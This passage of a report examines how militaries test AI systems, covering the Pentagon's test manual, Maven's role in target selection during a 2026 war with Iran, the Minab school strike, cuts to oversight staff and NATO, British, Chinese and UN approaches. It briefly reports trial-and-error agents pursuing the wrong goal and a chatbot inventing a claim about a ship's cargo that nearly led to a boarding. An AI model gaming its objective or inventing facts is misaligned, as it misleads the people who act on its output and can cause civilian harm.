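The manual also sets testers several tasks, most of which examiners of human scouts don't need to do in any form. Testers must measure how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and find out whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. After a system enters service, they must make it possible to detect data drift (a gradual change in the data it receives) and to return to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

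### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which people provide the right answers. It leaves out newer methods such as reinforcement learning and generative AI, which the department planned to add once test procedures for them had matured. It therefore covers the drone's perception network but not a flight policy learned by trial and error. Yet agents trained by trial and error are some of the clearest cases of machines skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

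Despite the exclusion, the department's general rules still require such systems to be tested, but testers have to work out for themselves what makes a good test. This is particularly hard for language models, whose output can take any number of forms and may change when the same question is repeated.

US forces have used AI in combat without waiting for the procedures. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. It helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By the 38th day there had been 13,000 strikes. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) gives a total of 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of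 them.

Someone may still have tested Claude for the job, but the December 2024 manual contained no procedures for doing so. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry thought Pentagon policy still did not account for how unreliable language models can be. They cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That benchmark dates from 2025 and doesn't involve choosing targets, so it is weak evidence about Maven. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a case closer to military work. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

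### The case for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules that are not required by law. It also required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The presidential memorandum of June repeated this deadline. Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum also called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it.

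The Pentagon is also moving urgently on drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists cover career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing, though later guidance may cover it.

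Defenders of faster fielding argue that people also die because of delays. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved, and according to Kraus, a member of the Maven team later argued that the ten would have lived if AI had been analysing the drone's video. He may be partly right, because an Air Force review found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, and software might have drawn attention to the child. But the operators' main error was mistaking an aid worker for a militant, and a network that detects people can't tell the two apart.

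There is some evidence that even a network as unreliable as Maven's early ones can help. During one US raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Supporters also expect China to automate its forces whatever the United States does, and they fear that an army that waits for perfect tests will face a faster opponent.

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They think many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and that what counts is how widely an army can use a technology, not whether it is first to field it. But they argue that skipping evaluation defeats this purpose, because soldiers stop using a tool once it has failed them in ways nobody warned them about. Maven's history supports them, since the first special operators who received it in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. The department also missed its July 2026 deadline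 for demonstrating its main AI projects, so removing barriers has not yet brought all the promised speed.

Thirty days may be long enough to test a language model for a single job, because the tests need no flying hours. If 20 analysts each checked 48 of its target recommendations a day, at ten minutes apiece, they would get through 19,200 in 20 working days. If they found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1 in 6,400 (3 / 19,200), provided that the cases were independent and resembled real ones. That could still mean up to about two wrong targets in 13,000 strikes. The army would also need 20 skilled people free of other duties, and a large collection of sites whose true identity it already knew.

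### Who does the testing

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody other than a weapon's developers and buyers would judge whether it works. In May 2025, less than six months after the office's Manual 5000.101 took effect, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. In his memorandum, he described some of its functions as redundant and said he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The cut weakened the independent check on testing and left fewer people to write the missing procedures for language models. It did not halve the amount of testing, because the armed services' own testers carry out most of the trials.

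A second office is meant to make sure that the department uses AI responsibly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that a shortage of staff had hampered this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. It adds that a council meant to settle shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the staff were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

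The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. The three people in post don't test these systems, but they are supposed to provide the guidance and tools that others use. The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four replied that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor what the system produced. Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, but a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system can't be confident of detecting data drift.

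### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, but the US government has not publicly accepted this.

Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its own inquiry, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Members of Congress had asked for the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). That month, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off ordering the usual review of the intelligence behind such a strike.

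In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need. As Torpey reports them, the conclusions address what US forces failed to check but do not establish what part software played.

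The public allegations about the software come from the press. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who described failures of bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. US databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

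Some users reportedly expected Maven to point out old or contradictory records. It is unclear why, but they may have expected the software to act as a colleague would. An experienced analyst who saw a playground in a picture of a barracks would probably ask about it, but software checks for contradictions only if someone has built it to.

Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added features that check for inconsistencies and for reasons to reject a target. These additions don't contradict its denial, because software can work as designed and still lack a check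 that its users believe it has. No one has shown that Claude had a part in choosing the school. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June 2026 that he didn't know what role, if any, it had played.

If the officials' account is right, ordinary tests could have exposed each of the causes beforehand.

| Alleged cause | Test that could have exposed it |
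| --- | --- |
| Out-of-date records | Compare a random sample of target records with recent satellite images |
| A warning that did not reach the planners | Enter a correction in one database and see whether it reaches the target list |
| Reliance on Maven to notice contradictions | Hide out-of-date records in an exercise, then count how many the software flags and how many its users catch |
| Too little time to check | Repeat the exercise at the pace of a real opening attack |

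The first test takes little work. If 2 per cent of the records were out of date, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95). The sample would then reveal a problem with the database, but it would probably not include this particular school. To protect one school, somebody has to check every target before the attack.

The exercise with hidden records would help to separate the other causes. Suppose the organisers hide 50 out-of-date records among 1,000 targets, the software flags none, and the reviewers catch ten in a day. If they catch 40 when given a week, the pace causes most of the misses. If they still catch only ten, they may be relying on the software or may lack the images they need. The manual's instruction to measure whether users can predict a system's behaviour points towards this kind of test.

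The reported error was in a database record, so secret test pictures, the manual's best idea, would probably not have helped. A network that recognised every building perfectly could still have passed that record on. Directive 3000.09 might not have helped either, because it is about weapons, and the missiles apparently hit the place they were aimed at.

People made such mistakes long before they had AI. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make such errors faster. He thinks it matters more that somebody checks the result afterwards than whether a person or a machine decides. By the time of the strike, the department had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, according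 to Torpey. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules, JSP 936, in November 2024 under the title *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. They apply across the armed forces and the ministry and, unlike Directive 3000.09, don't exempt unarmed scouting drones. Teams must manage an AI system's risks for as long as it is in use, and senior officers in each part of the organisation are responsible for ensuring this. The rules mainly set out who must produce evidence and who must approve it. They don't set a numerical pass mark, which is reasonable because they cover both payroll software and missiles, but its absence makes British testing hard to judge from outside.

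NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Its reliability principle, which closely resembles the American one, is that an AI system should have well-defined uses and its owners should test it for those uses throughout its life. This is easier to apply to a neural network that only recognises tanks than to a language model that both summarises reports and ranks targets, because each job needs its own tests. In 2024 the alliance revised its strategy and called for a shared network of AI test sites, but member states still do most testing of their own weapons.

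NATO is also under pressure to move quickly. In spring 2025 it bought its own version of the Maven Smart System. The alliance described the purchase as one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from defining the requirement to acquiring the system. American experience with the software presumably gave NATO some reassurance, but NATO staff will use it with different data and for different tasks, so they need their own test results.

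Far less is public about China. Its government has told other states that weapons should remain under human control, and in 2022 it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal, free of any human control, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature would concern any tester. But most analysts read the proposal as banning only weapons that have all five features, and under that reading a weapon with an off switch would not be banned.

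None of this shows how the Chinese armed forces test their machines. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts in 2024 and found that many doubted whether military AI was trustworthy enough, and that some considered China's testing and standards inadequate. Such articles show that Chinese specialists know about the problem, but they are poor evidence of whether China tests more or less than the United States.

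### What the UN talks leave open

In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat reported that states did not decide whether the text would be legally binding, and that the United States had wanted a slower path to a non-binding agreement.

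States have not yet agreed on a text, so almost all questions about testing remain open. In 2019 they adopted principles that call for risk assessments and precautions during design, development, testing and deployment but prescribe no method. The drafters will have to decide whether testers must be independent of the developers, whether tests must include unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception, and whether a retrained weapon counts as a new one. They could also set a pass mark, perhaps based on human performance, or leave that to each state.

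Enforcing any of this would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may contain different networks, and an army can replace one network with another overnight. A state that shared its test results would also reveal where its weapons fail. States may be unlikely to accept more than a duty to test by a common method and to declare that they have done so.

An agreement limited to weapons that select their own targets would also leave out systems like Maven, in which a person approves each target. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."
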